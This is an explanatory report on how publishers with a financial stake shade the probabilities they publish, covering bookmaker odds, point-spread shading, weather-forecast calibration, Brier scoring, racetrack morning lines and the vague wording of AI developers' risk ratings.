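# Probability estimates from parties who profit from the number they publish

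## Prices, forecasts and published probabilities

A published probability is a statement of how likely something is, issued for others to use. Weather services publish the chance of rain, and bookmakers publish odds on tennis matches. Insurers quote premiums, from which a buyer can estimate how likely a claim must be for the policy to break even. AI developers now publish ratings of the risk that their models will contribute to a catastrophe.

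Many of these publishers have a financial interest in the number itself. A bookmaker earns more by offering odds a little worse than the true chances warrant, and a company selling an AI model has reason to prefer a low risk rating. In this report, a publisher's stake is what the publisher gains or loses depending on the number published, apart from whether the number proves accurate. It does not mean the sum a bettor wagers. A stake can tempt a publisher to move the number away from what the publisher believes. Bookmakers call this shading, and the term applies to other publishers too. Bookmakers are the best-measured case, because economists can compare their odds with the results of hundreds of thousands of matches.

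### What odds reveal about a belief

A belief, a forecast and a price can all take the form of a percentage, which makes them easy to confuse. A belief is what someone privately thinks the chance is. A forecast is a number that person publishes to inform others, and if they have no stake in its value, there is little reason for it to differ from their belief. A price is an offer to trade, which the seller sets to make money. It depends on the seller's belief, but also on costs, competitors and what customers will accept.

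Odds are prices, and one division converts them into implied probabilities. *Basics of Betting Markets* (Whelan, 2026), a set of lecture notes from University College Dublin, starts from decimal odds, which give the total a bookmaker pays back on a winning one-euro bet, including the original euro. At odds of *D*, a bettor breaks even by winning a fraction 1/*D* of the time, and that fraction is the implied probability.

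Suppose a bookmaker offers odds of 1.80 on one tennis player and 2.00 on her opponent. The implied probabilities are 1/1.80, or 55.6%, and 1/2.00, or 50%. They add up to 105.6% rather than 100% because the odds include a margin, the share of each bet that the bookmaker expects to keep. Whelan writes the odds as *D* = (1 − *m*)/*p*, where *m* is the margin and *p* is the bookmaker's own probability that the player will win. If *m* is the same for both players, dividing each implied probability by 1.056 gives the bookmaker's own probabilities, 52.6% and 47.4%. The margin is 5.3% of the money bet, slightly less than the 5.6-point excess, and Whelan notes that people often confuse the two.

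Everything there depends on the "if". Behind each quote, as Whelan, in *Calculating the Bookmaker's Profit Margin*, puts it, are two hidden numbers, the assumed probability and the expected margin, and a reader sees only their combination. The same pair of odds fits quite different beliefs:

| Bookmaker's belief that the first player wins | Margin on the first player (odds 1.80) | Margin on the opponent (odds 2.00) |
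|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0% |
| 52.6% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 55% | 1% | 10% |

If we assume that the bookmaker expects no loss on either bet, the odds limit what the bookmaker can believe. A bookmaker who gave the first player more than a 55.6% chance would expect to lose money on bets on her at 1.80, and one who gave her less than 50% would expect to lose money on bets on her opponent at 2.00. The bookmaker's belief is therefore between 50% and 55.6%, but the odds don't show where in that range. The smaller the total margin, the narrower the range.

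The third row is closer to the usual pattern. Whelan and Hegarty (2026), in *Market Structure and Prices in Online Betting Markets*, treat odds as ordinary prices, higher for customers who care less about price, and find that bets on unlikely winners lose more per euro than bets on likely ones. Economists call this the favourite-longshot bias. Where it holds, simple rescaling gives the outsider a higher chance of winning than the bookmaker believes, 47.4% rather than 45% in the example. The standard formula also understates the cost of betting. It gives an average loss of 5.3% for the third row, but someone who bet equal sums on both players would lose 5.5% on average. The difference is small here, but *Calculating The Bookmaker's Margin* finds that average losses in football and tennis are consistently higher than the method taught in betting guides suggests.

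### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's stated probabilities imply. For example, it should rain on about one in five of the days given a 20% chance of rain. A single wet day does not refute such a forecast, so checking calibration requires many forecasts.

Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, ran this test on 14 months of forecasts for 42 places by The Weather Channel, an American commercial broadcaster. The channel gave a 20% chance of same-day rain 4,930 times. It rained on 5.5% of those occasions, or about 270 times, whereas a calibrated forecaster would have expected rain nearly 1,000 times. Forecasts from 40% to 90% were well calibrated.

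The broadcaster may have had a commercial motive for padding small chances of rain. Viewers forgive an umbrella they didn't need more readily than a soaking, and people at the company have given that as a reason. Bickel and Kim offer another explanation. The broadcaster's meteorologists edited a verbal description, such as "partly cloudy", rather than the probabilities themselves. Software then adjusted the numbers to fit, apparently treating every chance below 30% as much the same "dry" forecast. The calibration record is consistent with either explanation.

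A forecaster with nothing to sell can still be miscalibrated, so miscalibration alone does not prove a commercial stake. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) examined almost 13 million rain forecasts, including those of the National Weather Service, the US government's forecaster. The agency's probabilities were too low on average. Its three-day-ahead forecasts for the warm season averaged 15.8%, but it rained 21.9% of the time. Some of that gap probably arose because the agency's site left out chances of 0% and usually of 10%, and the researchers counted every blank as zero.

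Calibration has two other weaknesses as a test. First, a forecaster who says 21% every morning in a town where it rains on 21% of days is perfectly calibrated, but almost useless to anyone deciding whether to have a picnic. Second, the test needs a long run of similar events with known outcomes, which exists for rain but not for catastrophes.

### Scoring rules and the cost of shading

Calibration describes a forecaster's past record. A scoring rule grades each forecast once the outcome is known, so forecasters may try to improve their scores instead of their forecasts. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau described forecasters who did this as "hedging" or "playing the system". His paper *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) proposed a score designed to prevent this.

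In its simplest form the Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. (Brier's own version adds up the gaps for rain and for no rain, which doubles the total.) Take a forecaster who believes the chance is *p* and publishes *q*. With probability *p* the event happens and the penalty is (1 − *q*)²; otherwise it is *q*². The expected penalty is therefore

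*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The first term on the right reflects how uncertain the event is, and the forecaster can't change it. The second is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so honesty gives the lowest expected penalty. Subtracting the penalty from 1 turns it into a reward. A forecaster who believes the probability is 20% then expects a reward of 0.84 from publishing 20%, 0.8175 from publishing 5%, and 0.75 from publishing 50%. Some papers use penalties and others use rewards, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) warns, but the argument for honesty is the same.

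*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the general definition. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by publishing what they believe, and strictly proper if no other answer does as well. Many reasonable-looking rules are not proper. For example, if the penalty is the gap between the forecast and the outcome, rather than the square of that gap, a forecaster who believes an event has a 20% chance can reduce the expected penalty from 0.32 to 0.20 by publishing zero instead of 20%.

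Brier's forecasters worked for a weather bureau and had only the score to think about. Add a stake and the result changes in a way that simple algebra can follow. Let someone pay the forecaster *k* dollars times the Brier reward, and let the forecaster also gain *b* dollars for each unit by which the published number is higher, with *b* negative if a low number pays. The most profitable number to publish is

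*q* = *p* + *b*/(2*k*),

as long as that falls between 0 and 1. Say accuracy pays $100 times the reward, and every percentage point on the published figure costs the forecaster 20 cents in lost business, so that *b* is −20. The forecaster who believes 20% does best by publishing 10%. Double the payment for accuracy and the best answer rises to 15%.

Real publishers' incentives are less neat, but the formula shows that a reader would need to know the sign of the stake, which sets the direction of the shading, and its size relative to the reward for accuracy, which sets the distance. A reader who knew both could add the missing ten points back on. Under the squared penalty, small departures are penalized very little. Shading from 20% to 19% raises the expected penalty by 0.0001, so even a modest stake will move the published number slightly. With no payment for accuracy, the formula sets no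 stopping point short of 0 or 1, and any restraint has to come from elsewhere, such as the law or the publisher's fear that readers will stop believing the figures.

### Risk ratings for AI

Three kinds of organisation publish estimates of the risk from AI, and they sell different things. Developers, the companies that build AI models, sell access to the models whose dangers they rate, and some issue periodic risk reports on catastrophic harm. Evaluators are outside organisations that test models or review developers' claims, and they often need the developer's cooperation to see the evidence. Insurers sell cover against losses, and a premium implies a probability, as a bookmaker's odds do. A policy that costs $20,000 and pays $1 million breaks even at a 2% chance of a claim. The insurer's own estimate will normally be lower, because the premium also covers expenses, capital and uncertainty.

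AI developers mostly rate risks in words. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its *Risk Report* (2026) in February. The report's summary rates the risk from automated research as "very low" and the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", without giving percentages. Readers still treat such phrases as probabilities. In August, the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported the change as a rise in risk, much as one would report a move from 1% to 3%.

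But nobody has defined what probability "very low" stands for. The February rating for automated research relied on a survey of 16 employees, who judged whether the company's best model could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer they could choose was "<50% chance". The *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the evaluator METR, objected that an option such as "<1% chance" would come closer to "very low". That figure concerns what a model can do and not the chance of a catastrophe, so it doesn't define the rating, but it gives some idea of how wide a range of probabilities the words could cover. METR agreed that the risk was very low, largely on other evidence. In a later update Anthropic rated the risk from a newer model "very low, but higher than" for earlier ones, so the label already covers at least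 two levels of risk.

Vague terms such as "very low" are convenient for a publisher with a stake in the estimate, whether or not anyone exploits them. If "very low" can mean one in a thousand or one in a hundred, the publisher's estimate can change tenfold without a change in the published wording, and readers can't score it later with Brier's formula because they have no number to use.

Readers need to know when a publisher's stake affects its estimate, in which direction, by how much, and whether they can correct for it. The effect isn't always in the obvious direction. An insurer gains from a high estimate if customers will still pay the premium, and a developer might gain from one too, if alarm makes its product look powerful or leads to rules that burden its rivals more.

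A publisher's stake in a number is a reason to check it, but does not alone show that the number is distorted. Bookmakers, for example, profit from the margin in their odds, both on ordinary football bets and on Asian handicaps, which give the weaker team a head start in goals. In *Research on Economics of Sports Betting*, Whelan summarises work with Hegarty which found that the ordinary odds were biased as forecasts and the Asian handicap odds were not.

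## How bookmakers set a line for profit

In the popular account of bookmaking, the bookmaker picks a line that attracts equal money to each side, pays the winners with the losers' money, and keeps a commission whoever wins. If the business worked that way, the bookmaker would not need to forecast anything, and the line would reflect bettors' beliefs rather than the bookmaker's.

The account sounds most plausible for American football, where the usual line is a point spread. If the home team is a 3.5-point favourite, a bet on it pays only if it wins by four points or more, which bettors call covering the spread. A bet on the visitors pays if they win, or lose by three or fewer. A customer usually risks $110 to win $100 on either team. If 100 people make this bet on each team, the bookmaker collects $11,000 from the losers, pays $10,000 to the winners and keeps $1,000 at no risk.

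Levitt (2002), in *How Do Markets Function?*, proposed that a bookmaker who predicts games better than the customers do, and who also knows which teams they like to back, can earn more by leaving the money unbalanced than by balancing it. The bookmaker offers slightly poor terms on the popular team, and most customers back it anyway. The bookmaker may lose money on any single game, but over hundreds of games the edge should outweigh the luck.

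### What shading a point spread pays

Levitt's argument rests on a short formula. Let *v* be the commission on losing bets (0.1 in the example above), *f* the share of the money on the favourite, and *p* the chance that the favourite covers the spread. Bets on the favourite lose with probability 1 − *p*, and bets on the underdog lose with probability *p*. The share of the money that the bookmaker expects to win is therefore

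*w* = (1 − *p*)*f* + *p*(1 − *f*) = *f* + *p* − 2*pf*.

The bookmaker collects 1 + *v* for each unit of that share and pays out one unit on the rest. Expected profit per unit bet is

(1 + *v*)*w* − (1 − *w*) = (2 + *v*)(*f* + *p* − 2*pf*) − 1.

The same expression can be rearranged as

*v*/2 + 2(2 + *v*)(½ − *p*)(*f* − ½).

The term *v*/2 is what a balanced book earns. Everything after it is the gain from shading, and it is positive only if the favourite is less likely than not to cover and still attracts more than half the money. With a 10% commission, the formula gives these results:

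| Chance the favourite covers | Share of money on the favourite | Bookmaker's profit per unit | Average result of always backing the underdog, per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | any | 0.050 | −0.050 |
| 48% | 60% | 0.058 | −0.008 |
| 48% | 50% | 0.050 | −0.008 |
| 48% | 40% | 0.042 | −0.008 |
| 46% | 60% | 0.067 | +0.034 |

Shading the line by two percentage points raises profit from 0.05 to 0.0584, or about 17%, if 60% of the money stays on the favourite. If the worse terms on the favourite move enough money to the underdog to split the bets evenly, the gain disappears. If they move more than that, the bookmaker earns less than with an unshaded line.

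The bookmaker controls *p* by moving the spread. Requiring a 3-point favourite to win by more than 3.5 points lowers its chance of covering. How far the bookmaker should move the spread depends on how quickly customers react. Suppose 60% of the money is on the favourite at a fair line, and each percentage point taken off its chance of covering moves five percentage points of the money to the underdog. At 49%, the favourite still has 55% of the money, and profit is 0.0521. At 48%, the money is evenly split and the extra profit is gone. The most profitable line is at 49%, halfway between the fair line and the one that balances the money.

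Customers with no favourite team separately limit how far a bookmaker can distort the line. A bettor who wins a share *r* of bets gains *r* and loses (1 + *v*)(1 − *r*), and so breaks even when *r* is (1 + *v*)/(2 + *v*), or 52.4%. If the bookmaker sets the line so that the favourite covers only 48% of the time, the underdog covers 52% of the time, and someone who backs every underdog still loses slightly. The commission prevents anyone from profiting from the distortion alone as long as each side's chance of covering is within 2.4 percentage points of even. If the favourite covers only 46% of the time, backing every underdog wins 54% of bets and makes a profit. Levitt expected this to attract large sums, because anyone with a winning method could reinvest the profits or sell the picks to others.

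### Evidence from a football contest

Researchers can't easily test whether bookmakers balance their books, because bookmakers seldom reveal how much customers bet on each side. Levitt instead used picks from a contest that an online bookmaker ran during the 2001-02 National Football League (NFL) season. Each of the 285 entrants paid $250 and picked five games a week against the spread, for a total of about 20,000 picks.

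In almost half the games, at least two thirds of the picks fell on one side. Only a fifth of games had a split of 55 to 45 or closer, compared with the nearly two thirds that would have if entrants had chosen by tossing coins.

The imbalance in the picks was easy to foresee. Favourites drew 60.6% of the picks, and favourites playing away from home drew 68.2%. Levitt could explain almost half the variation between games from facts that anyone could look up beforehand, such as which teams were playing and which was at home. A bookmaker who wanted to balance the money could have used the same facts to adjust the line, so it seems unlikely that the picks were lopsided because the bookmaker misjudged the public.

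The results of games are consistent with this. Over 21 seasons and nearly 4,800 games, favourites, the popular side, covered the spread only 48.2% of the time, and visiting favourites 46.7%. Bookmakers seem to have shaded the line about as far as they safely could, and a little further for visiting favourites, whose figure is slightly outside the buffer. Betting against every visiting favourite would have won 53.3% of the time and made a small profit, roughly $2 for each $110 risked.

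Levitt estimated the bookmaker's gain at 20 to 30% of gross profit. He calculated a figure of 23% by combining the entrants' picks with the typical success rate of each kind of team, which implies that bettors should win 49.45% of the time. The entrants won 50.1%. At that rate, a bookmaker who had taken their picks as equal bets would have earned about 4.8%, slightly less than from a balanced book. Levitt could not tell whether the entrants were lucky or collectively knew something, so the 23% is an expected gain rather than an observed one.

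Levitt estimates that the gamble carries little risk. With 63% of the money on teams that cover 48% of the time, a bookmaker would expect to earn 6.1% over a season of 250 games and would lose money less than once in a hundred seasons. This assumes the bookmaker's probabilities are right. Levitt found no sign that any entrants could reliably beat them, since those who had done well earlier in the season did no better than the others afterwards.

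The study's weakness is that it used contest picks instead of cash bets. Every pick counted the same, whereas a real bookmaker may take $20 from one customer and $20,000 from another. If a few rich bettors regularly backed the underdogs, the money could balance even though the picks did not. The prize structure may also have affected the picks. Sixty percent of the pool went to the winner, which gave entrants a reason to choose teams their rivals would avoid.

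### Tests on real bets

*Illegal Sports Bookmakers* (Strumpf, 2003) uses financial records that police seized from illegal bookmakers in and around New York between 1995 and 2000. None of these bookmakers kept a balanced book. The largest often won or lost $100,000 in a day on about $500,000 of bets, although he had cheap ways to offset the risk. He also didn't move his prices much to attract money to the other side. When he stood to lose $25,000 on a baseball team, he raised the implied probability on that team by only 0.4 percentage points.

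This bookmaker did shade his odds, but only for particular customers. Callers gave their names before they heard the odds, so he could quote a worse price to anyone whose loyalties he knew. He had to be sure of those loyalties, because poor odds on one team mean generous odds on its opponent. A quarter of his customers backed the New York Yankees in at least 90% of their bets on the team's games, and Strumpf estimated that they would pay an extra 4.2 cents per dollar to do so. The bookmaker stayed close to the Las Vegas odds for most callers, and across all customers the practice added only about 0.3 cents per dollar bet, compared with a normal commission of two to three cents. These records come from bookmakers who got caught, who may have taken more risks than their competitors.

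The closest check on Levitt for legal football betting comes from Paul and Weinbach (2011). In *NFL bettor biases and price setting*, they compared the money bet at one online bookmaker with the number of bets at several others. In both sets of data, large favourites and visiting favourites attracted significantly more than half the betting, so the imbalance in Levitt's contest did not arise only because every pick was the same size. They also found that betting against the public on point spreads was profitable, which suggests that bookmakers do not always stay inside the buffer.

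Whether unbalanced books earn more is harder to establish. Humphreys (2010), in *Prices, Point Spreads and Profits*, examined four online bookmakers over the 2005 to 2008 seasons. In about nine games out of ten, the bets were split too unevenly to guarantee a profit whichever team covered. He simulated the bookmakers' returns, assuming that bets on each side were the same average size and that customers bet at the closing line, the last one before the game. The returns were 3.7%, 7.7%, 5.0% and 5.5% in the four seasons, against a guaranteed 5% from a balanced book. The average, about 5.5%, is a tenth higher than the balanced return. This gain is much smaller than Levitt's, and four seasons are too few to separate it from luck. In 2005, for instance, most bets were on favourites, which covered in 55% of games, so the return fell below 5%.

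Humphreys also tested the lines as forecasts. If a spread is unbiased, the actual winning margin should equal it on average, and in most seasons he could not reject that hypothesis. But a line can pass this test and still be profitably shaded. Final margins in his data scatter around the line by about 13 points. If they follow a bell curve, a shift of only about two thirds of a point in the spread lowers a favourite's chance of covering from 50% to 48%. The average error over a season of 256 games is uncertain by about 0.8 points, so the test can miss a shift that small. Levitt's 21 seasons of data were enough to detect it.

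### Why longshots cost more

In a point-spread bet, both sides have roughly even chances. Most soccer bets are on who wins, where the favourite may have an 80% chance and the outsider a very small one. These are the bets that show the favourite-longshot bias, which economists have often explained by assuming that gamblers enjoy risk or overrate small chances. Whelan and Hegarty explain it without either assumption, using a model in which bettors disagree but are right on average.

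In their example, which ignores draws, Manchester City has an 80% chance of beating Burnley, and Burnley has a 20% chance of winning. Fair odds are 1.25 on City and 5.00 on Burnley. The most optimistic supporters of each side overrate its chance by ten percentage points. City's optimists think it has a 90% chance and will accept odds as low as 1.11, a ninth below fair. Burnley's optimists think it has a 30% chance and will accept 3.33, a third below fair. (Whelan's summary calls this 50% worse, which is the rise in implied probability from 20% to 30%.) The same ten-point error therefore leads the outsider's supporters to accept much worse value.

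The most profitable price depends on how many customers a firm loses by raising it. Hegarty and Whelan (2023), in *Disagreement and Market Structure in Betting Markets*, give the example of a favourite with a 70% chance of winning, when bettors' estimates of that chance are spread evenly between 60% and 80%. At fair odds, half of them back the favourite and half the outsider. If the bookmaker cuts both odds by 10%, only 11% still back the favourite, but 33% still back the outsider. Demand for the outsider is less sensitive to price, so a profit-seeking bookmaker builds a larger margin into its odds.

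For a bookmaker with no competitors and no running costs, the model has a neat solution. If an event has true probability *p* and the most optimistic bettor believes *p* + *s*, with beliefs spread evenly around the truth, the implied probability that earns the most is

√(*p*(*p* + *s*)).

The bookmaker's quoted probability always falls between the true probability and the optimist's belief. For City it is √(0.8 × 0.9), or 84.9%, which gives odds of 1.18, about 6% below fair. For Burnley it is √(0.2 × 0.3), or 24.5%, which gives odds of 4.08, about 18% below fair. Rescaling the two figures to add up to 100% would still leave Burnley at 22.4%, above the true 20%.

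The average loss rates on over 150,000 European soccer matches fit this pattern, but they would also fit several other theories. The results for draws help distinguish between them. Whelan (2026) explains in *Applications of the Monopoly Model* that if Arsenal and Chelsea are evenly matched, one bettor may give Arsenal a 40% chance and another may give Chelsea 40%, but the two can agree about the draw. With less disagreement there are fewer optimists to overcharge, so draws should often be better value than equally likely wins by outsiders. The data show this difference, which a taste for risk would not produce because the two bets are equally risky.

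Another long-standing explanation for the bias is that bookmakers shorten the odds on outsiders to protect themselves from people with inside information. Whelan finds that, with realistic beliefs, insiders barely affect the bias, and that more than a few of them would make the market unprofitable to run. In 2024, Whelan explored the possibility that bookmakers' dislike of risk also produces the bias. This may add to the effect of disagreement, but it is hard to reconcile with the large gambles in Strumpf's records.

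Price sensitivity also explains why Asian handicap odds on the same matches lack the bias. Professional gamblers favour this market and will move their money for a slightly better price, so a bookmaker who overcharged on one side would quickly lose business. The handicap leaves few extreme outsiders, but the two markets still differ when Hegarty and Whelan compare bets with similar chances of winning. Whelan notes in *Forecasting Soccer Matches with Betting Odds* that prices differ between the markets even when the same bookmakers quote on the same games. Since a bookmaker has the same beliefs about a match in both markets, the difference must come from the customers and the competition.

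American football bettors overpay for favourites and soccer bettors overpay for outsiders, so there is no general rule about which side a bookmaker shades. In both sports, the worse price goes to the customers least likely to leave because of it. Someone trying to correct a line therefore needs to know who is betting on each side.

### Restrictions on winning customers

All of this assumes that a bettor who spots a bad price can bet against it. Many bookmakers don't allow that for long.

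Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner (2017), in *Beating the bookies with their own numbers*, tested this with their own money. They first checked the accuracy of bookmakers' forecasts, using 479,440 soccer matches and the average odds of up to 32 bookmakers. After a nearly constant deduction of three to six percentage points, the average implied probabilities matched the results very closely. Such a deduction is a much larger share of a small probability than of a large one. On their fitted line for home wins, an implied probability of 80% corresponds to a true chance of about 77%, and 20% to about 17%. Bettors would therefore lose, on average, about 4% of their stakes at 80% and 17% at 20%, which is the favourite-longshot bias again.

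They then treated the average as accurate and looked for individual bookmakers whose odds were well above it. A bookmaker might offer such odds to win new customers or to offset bets already taken. In a ten-year simulation, the method returned 3.5% on 56,435 bets, while random bets at the best available odds lost 3.3%. With real money, the researchers made $957.50 on 265 bets of about $50. The live test proves little by itself, since even when combined with an earlier trial on paper, there was a 1-in-11 chance of doing as well by luck. But within a few months bookmakers began restricting the researchers' accounts, with one accepting no more than $1.25, and the researchers had to stop.

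A regulator has since confirmed the practice with the companies' own data. The Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2025) contains an analysis comparing customers' betting limits at the state's licensed bookmakers with how often each customer had "beaten the closing line" (obtained better odds than those on offer when betting closed). This measures skill better than winnings do, because it depends less on luck. Customers who consistently beat the closing line were more likely to have reduced limits, and those who didn't were more likely to have raised ones. Most limits stayed the same over the next six months, even for customers whose record had changed substantially.

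According to the Daily Hampshire Gazette, 0.64% of accounts had reduced limits, less than the roughly 1% that betting companies had cited. But about 70% of those accounts could bet less than a quarter of the normal maximum, and one in eight could bet less than a hundredth. In Britain, the Racing Post's *Betting account restrictions on the rise* reports that 31.9% of almost 10,000 people who answered the paper's survey had faced a restriction in the previous year. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the British one counts people, many with several accounts, and a racing newspaper's survey is likely to attract keen bettors and those with a grievance.

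The accuracy of a line depends less on how many customers a bookmaker restricts than on which ones. A fraction of a percent could include most of the people able to recognise a bad price, whose bets would make it expensive for the bookmaker. Limiting a bettor with a 5% edge to a $10 bet instead of a $10,000 one cuts the bookmaker's expected loss from $500 to 50 cents.

Hegarty and Whelan distinguish "sharp" bookmakers from "soft" ones. Sharp firms, which dominate Asian handicap betting, accept large bets from professionals at low margins and use those bets to improve their odds. Soft firms, which dominate ordinary retail betting in Europe, keep high margins, spend heavily on marketing and restrict winners. They appear to compete on price on comparison websites, but a customer who picks the best odds can often place only a small bet. Few ordinary bettors use sharp firms, because these firms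 lack licences in most European countries. Some sharp firms also sell their probability estimates to soft ones, which can then decide how far from an accurate forecast to set their odds.

In December 2025, the Massachusetts commission voted 5–0 to advance a rule requiring bookmakers to tell customers why they have limited their bets (Edelstein, 2025). It has since adopted the rule with a 48-hour deadline, according to *Massachusetts wants a good reason for 'limiting' sports bettors*. Skilled bettors will learn why their bets are limited, but they still won't be able to bet enough to correct the price.

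A bookmaker's line therefore combines a good forecast with a distortion, which is limited by what the bookmaker stands to lose from being wrong. Shading would have worsened the scores of Brier's forecasters, whereas a bookmaker who shades loses money to customers who take the better side of the bet, and can reduce those losses by turning them away. In the football data the distortion is about two percentage points for favourites in general and somewhat more for visiting favourites. A retail line from a firm that restricts winning customers deserves less trust than one that professionals can bet against freely, especially on outsiders, even if the firm's private forecast is just as good.

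## Published odds on which the publisher never pays

Bookmakers who post bad odds can lose money to customers who notice, but North American racetracks publish odds that carry no such risk. On the morning of a race, the track's oddsmaker gives every horse morning-line odds, which the track posts online and prints in the race card, a pamphlet for visitors. Nobody can bet at these odds. The payout on a winning horse is calculated from how much customers bet on each horse, not from the morning line.

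In *The Favorite-Longshot Midas* (2018), Green, Lee and Rothschild argued that tracks profit from the morning line because it misleads casual bettors, which gives professionals a reason to bet against them. A revised version, *Parallax and Tax* (2019), changed several of the main figures and was more cautious about whether tracks mislead bettors on purpose. The study has circulated as a working paper, and Green's website lists it as an invited revision at the *Review of Economic Studies*.

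### How a misleading forecast can pay

Racetracks in the United States use pooled, or parimutuel, betting. All the money bet on which horse will win a race goes into one pool. The track keeps a fixed share, the takeout, and divides the rest among the people who backed the winner. State law limits the takeout, which at the tracks in the study ranged from 15 to 21% for simple bets and from 12 to 31% for combinations, such as naming the first two horses in order. The track earns the same whichever horse wins, so it gains only by attracting more bets.

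Casual bettors pay the full takeout, and many know little about the horses beyond what is on the race card. Professionals bet large sums by computer, usually in the last minutes or seconds, when the live odds are closest to the final ones. Tracks return part of each professional bet, win or lose, as a rebate. If the crowd judged every horse correctly, a professional could break even only with a rebate equal to the whole takeout, which would leave the track nothing. So in the researchers' model, a track makes money from professionals only when casual bettors misjudge the horses' chances.

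The simplest example has two horses and a takeout of 20%. The favourite's true chance is 60%, but the morning line rates the horses as equal. Casual bettors believe it and put half their money on each horse, so a winning $1 bet on either pays $1.60. A $1 bet on the favourite is worth 96 cents on average (60% of $1.60), and a $1 bet on the outsider is worth 64 cents.

In the model, the track's most profitable rebate to professionals is 12.8 cents per dollar bet. Professionals bet on the favourite until its average return falls to 87.2 cents per dollar, when the rebate just covers their loss. That takes about 11 cents of professional money for each casual dollar. The track keeps 7.2 cents of each professional dollar, which adds 0.8 cents to the 20 cents it takes from each casual dollar. Since the professionals break even, casual bettors lose the full 20.8 cents per dollar, although the law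 allows the track to charge them only 20 cents.

Larger errors pay much better:

| Chance the morning line gives the favourite (true chance 60%) | Track's extra income per $100 of casual bets |
|---|---|
| 60% | $0.00 |
| 55% | $0.20 |
| 50% | $0.81 |
| 40% | $3.20 |
| 70% | $0.88 |

Doubling the error roughly quadruples the extra income. Overrating the favourite pays about as well as underrating it, so the incentive alone doesn't explain why tracks would lean one way. Green and colleagues suggest that the direction depends on how fast customers leave as the errors grow, and that underrating the favourite is safer if large errors drive people away quickly. They also mention a simpler possibility, that a race seems more exciting if it looks close.

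### What the morning lines got wrong

Tracks don't keep a public archive of old race cards, so the researchers downloaded the morning lines every day for 17 months between 2016 and 2018. They kept the 30 tracks with at least 5,000 starts, where a start is one horse in one race. Those tracks had 238,297 starts in 30,631 races.

Racing odds give the profit on a winning $1 bet, so 30/1 pays $30 plus the original dollar. As with a bookmaker's odds, the implied probabilities for the horses in a race add up to more than 100%. Trainer Magazine's *Odds Makers* gives the normal total for a morning line as 122 to 126%. When the probabilities are rescaled to total 100%, odds of 1/1 imply a chance of about 40% rather than 50%.

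| Morning-line odds | Chance implied, after rescaling | Horses that won |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1 | about 40% | 56% of 557 |
| 30/1 | about 3% | 1.1% of 7,869 |
| 50/1 or longer | about 2% | 0.3% of 588 |

According to the 2018 version, horses listed at 1/1 win nearly two in three races. The revision lowers that to 56%, which is still far above what the line implies. Horses with an implied chance above roughly 15% won more often than the line implied, and those below that won less often.

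The horses that oddsmakers rated highest won more often than the line implied, so something other than carelessness was moving the published numbers towards the middle. Random errors would have had the opposite effect, because the top-rated horses would have included many that the oddsmakers had overrated by chance, and the group would have won less often than the line implied.

The pool's odds moved as they should if the researchers' account is right. In a separate set of 6,500 races, the live odds started close to the morning line. The favourite's odds then shortened and the outsider's lengthened, fastest just before the start, which means late money went mainly to favourites. This corrected only part of the error, and the favourite-longshot bias remained in the final odds. A $1 bet returned 85 cents on average on a 1/1 horse and 63 cents on a 30/1 horse.

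### Innocent explanations

Oddsmakers say they are forecasting how the crowd will bet, not which horse will win, and America's Best Racing's *Morning Line Odds as a Betting Tool* describes the same purpose. The morning-line favourite is also the public's favourite in more than 70% of races at most major tracks, according to America's Best Racing's *Use the Morning Line to Your Advantage*. But the odds can be misleading even when the horses are ranked correctly. Horses listed at 1/1 started at 1/2 on average, and those listed at 30/1 started at longer than 50/1. Oddsmakers could have predicted the crowd better by publishing more extreme odds.

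Horse Racing Nation's *What are the reasons for morning-line odds errors?* attributes some errors to horses that withdraw after the oddsmaker has set the line, particularly favourites, whose supporters then bet on other horses. Withdrawals should shorten the odds on every remaining horse, but the odds on outsiders lengthened.

Convention and embarrassment are better explanations. Oddsmakers rarely go above 30/1, so a hopeless horse gets the same odds as a merely poor one. Green and colleagues quote an oddsmaker who admits to being conservative because nobody wants to see a horse listed at 30/1 start at 5/1. Dave Brower, a harness-racing oddsmaker, says in Harness Racing Update's *Inside the world of Morning-Line Odds Makers* that no one has ever written to praise a morning line. If people complain about a few spectacular misses and ignore many small ones, oddsmakers have reason to avoid extreme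 numbers even if they never consider the track's income.

The main evidence against a purely innocent explanation is that tracks differ. The morning line was well calibrated at some tracks, including Indiana, where the final odds had little or no favourite-longshot bias, but it was badly compressed at others, such as Charles Town in West Virginia. Across the 30 tracks, a less accurate morning line went with a stronger bias in the final odds (a correlation of 0.63 in absolute value). Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, attributed the bias to bettors misjudging probabilities, but there is no obvious reason why bettors would do so at some tracks and not others.

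Evidence from Hong Kong, Japan and New Zealand is consistent with this. Race cards there give ratings instead of morning-line odds, and earlier studies found no favourite-longshot bias in the final odds. But these are only three places, and their racing differs from American racing in other ways.

Bettors' preferences could also cause the bias in the morning line. If the customers at one track like outsiders, an honest oddsmaker who predicts their bets will publish short odds on outsiders, and the line and the final odds will share a bias that the line did not create. This possibility weakens the correlation as evidence that the line misleads people, but it can't fully explain the bias, because the morning lines were more biased than the final odds they were supposed to predict.

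None of this shows why a track publishes a poor line. The 2018 paper called the deception strategic, while the revision says that the evidence does not establish intent. The revision's one anecdote about motive concerns Canterbury Park in Minnesota, where on-track betting was falling and the line was one of the most misleading. That would be consistent with a struggling track worrying less about losing customers later. Its horses listed at 30/1 lost all 97 of their races. This would happen about 6% of the time even with an accurate line, but its horses at 15/1 and 20/1 also won much less often than the line implied.

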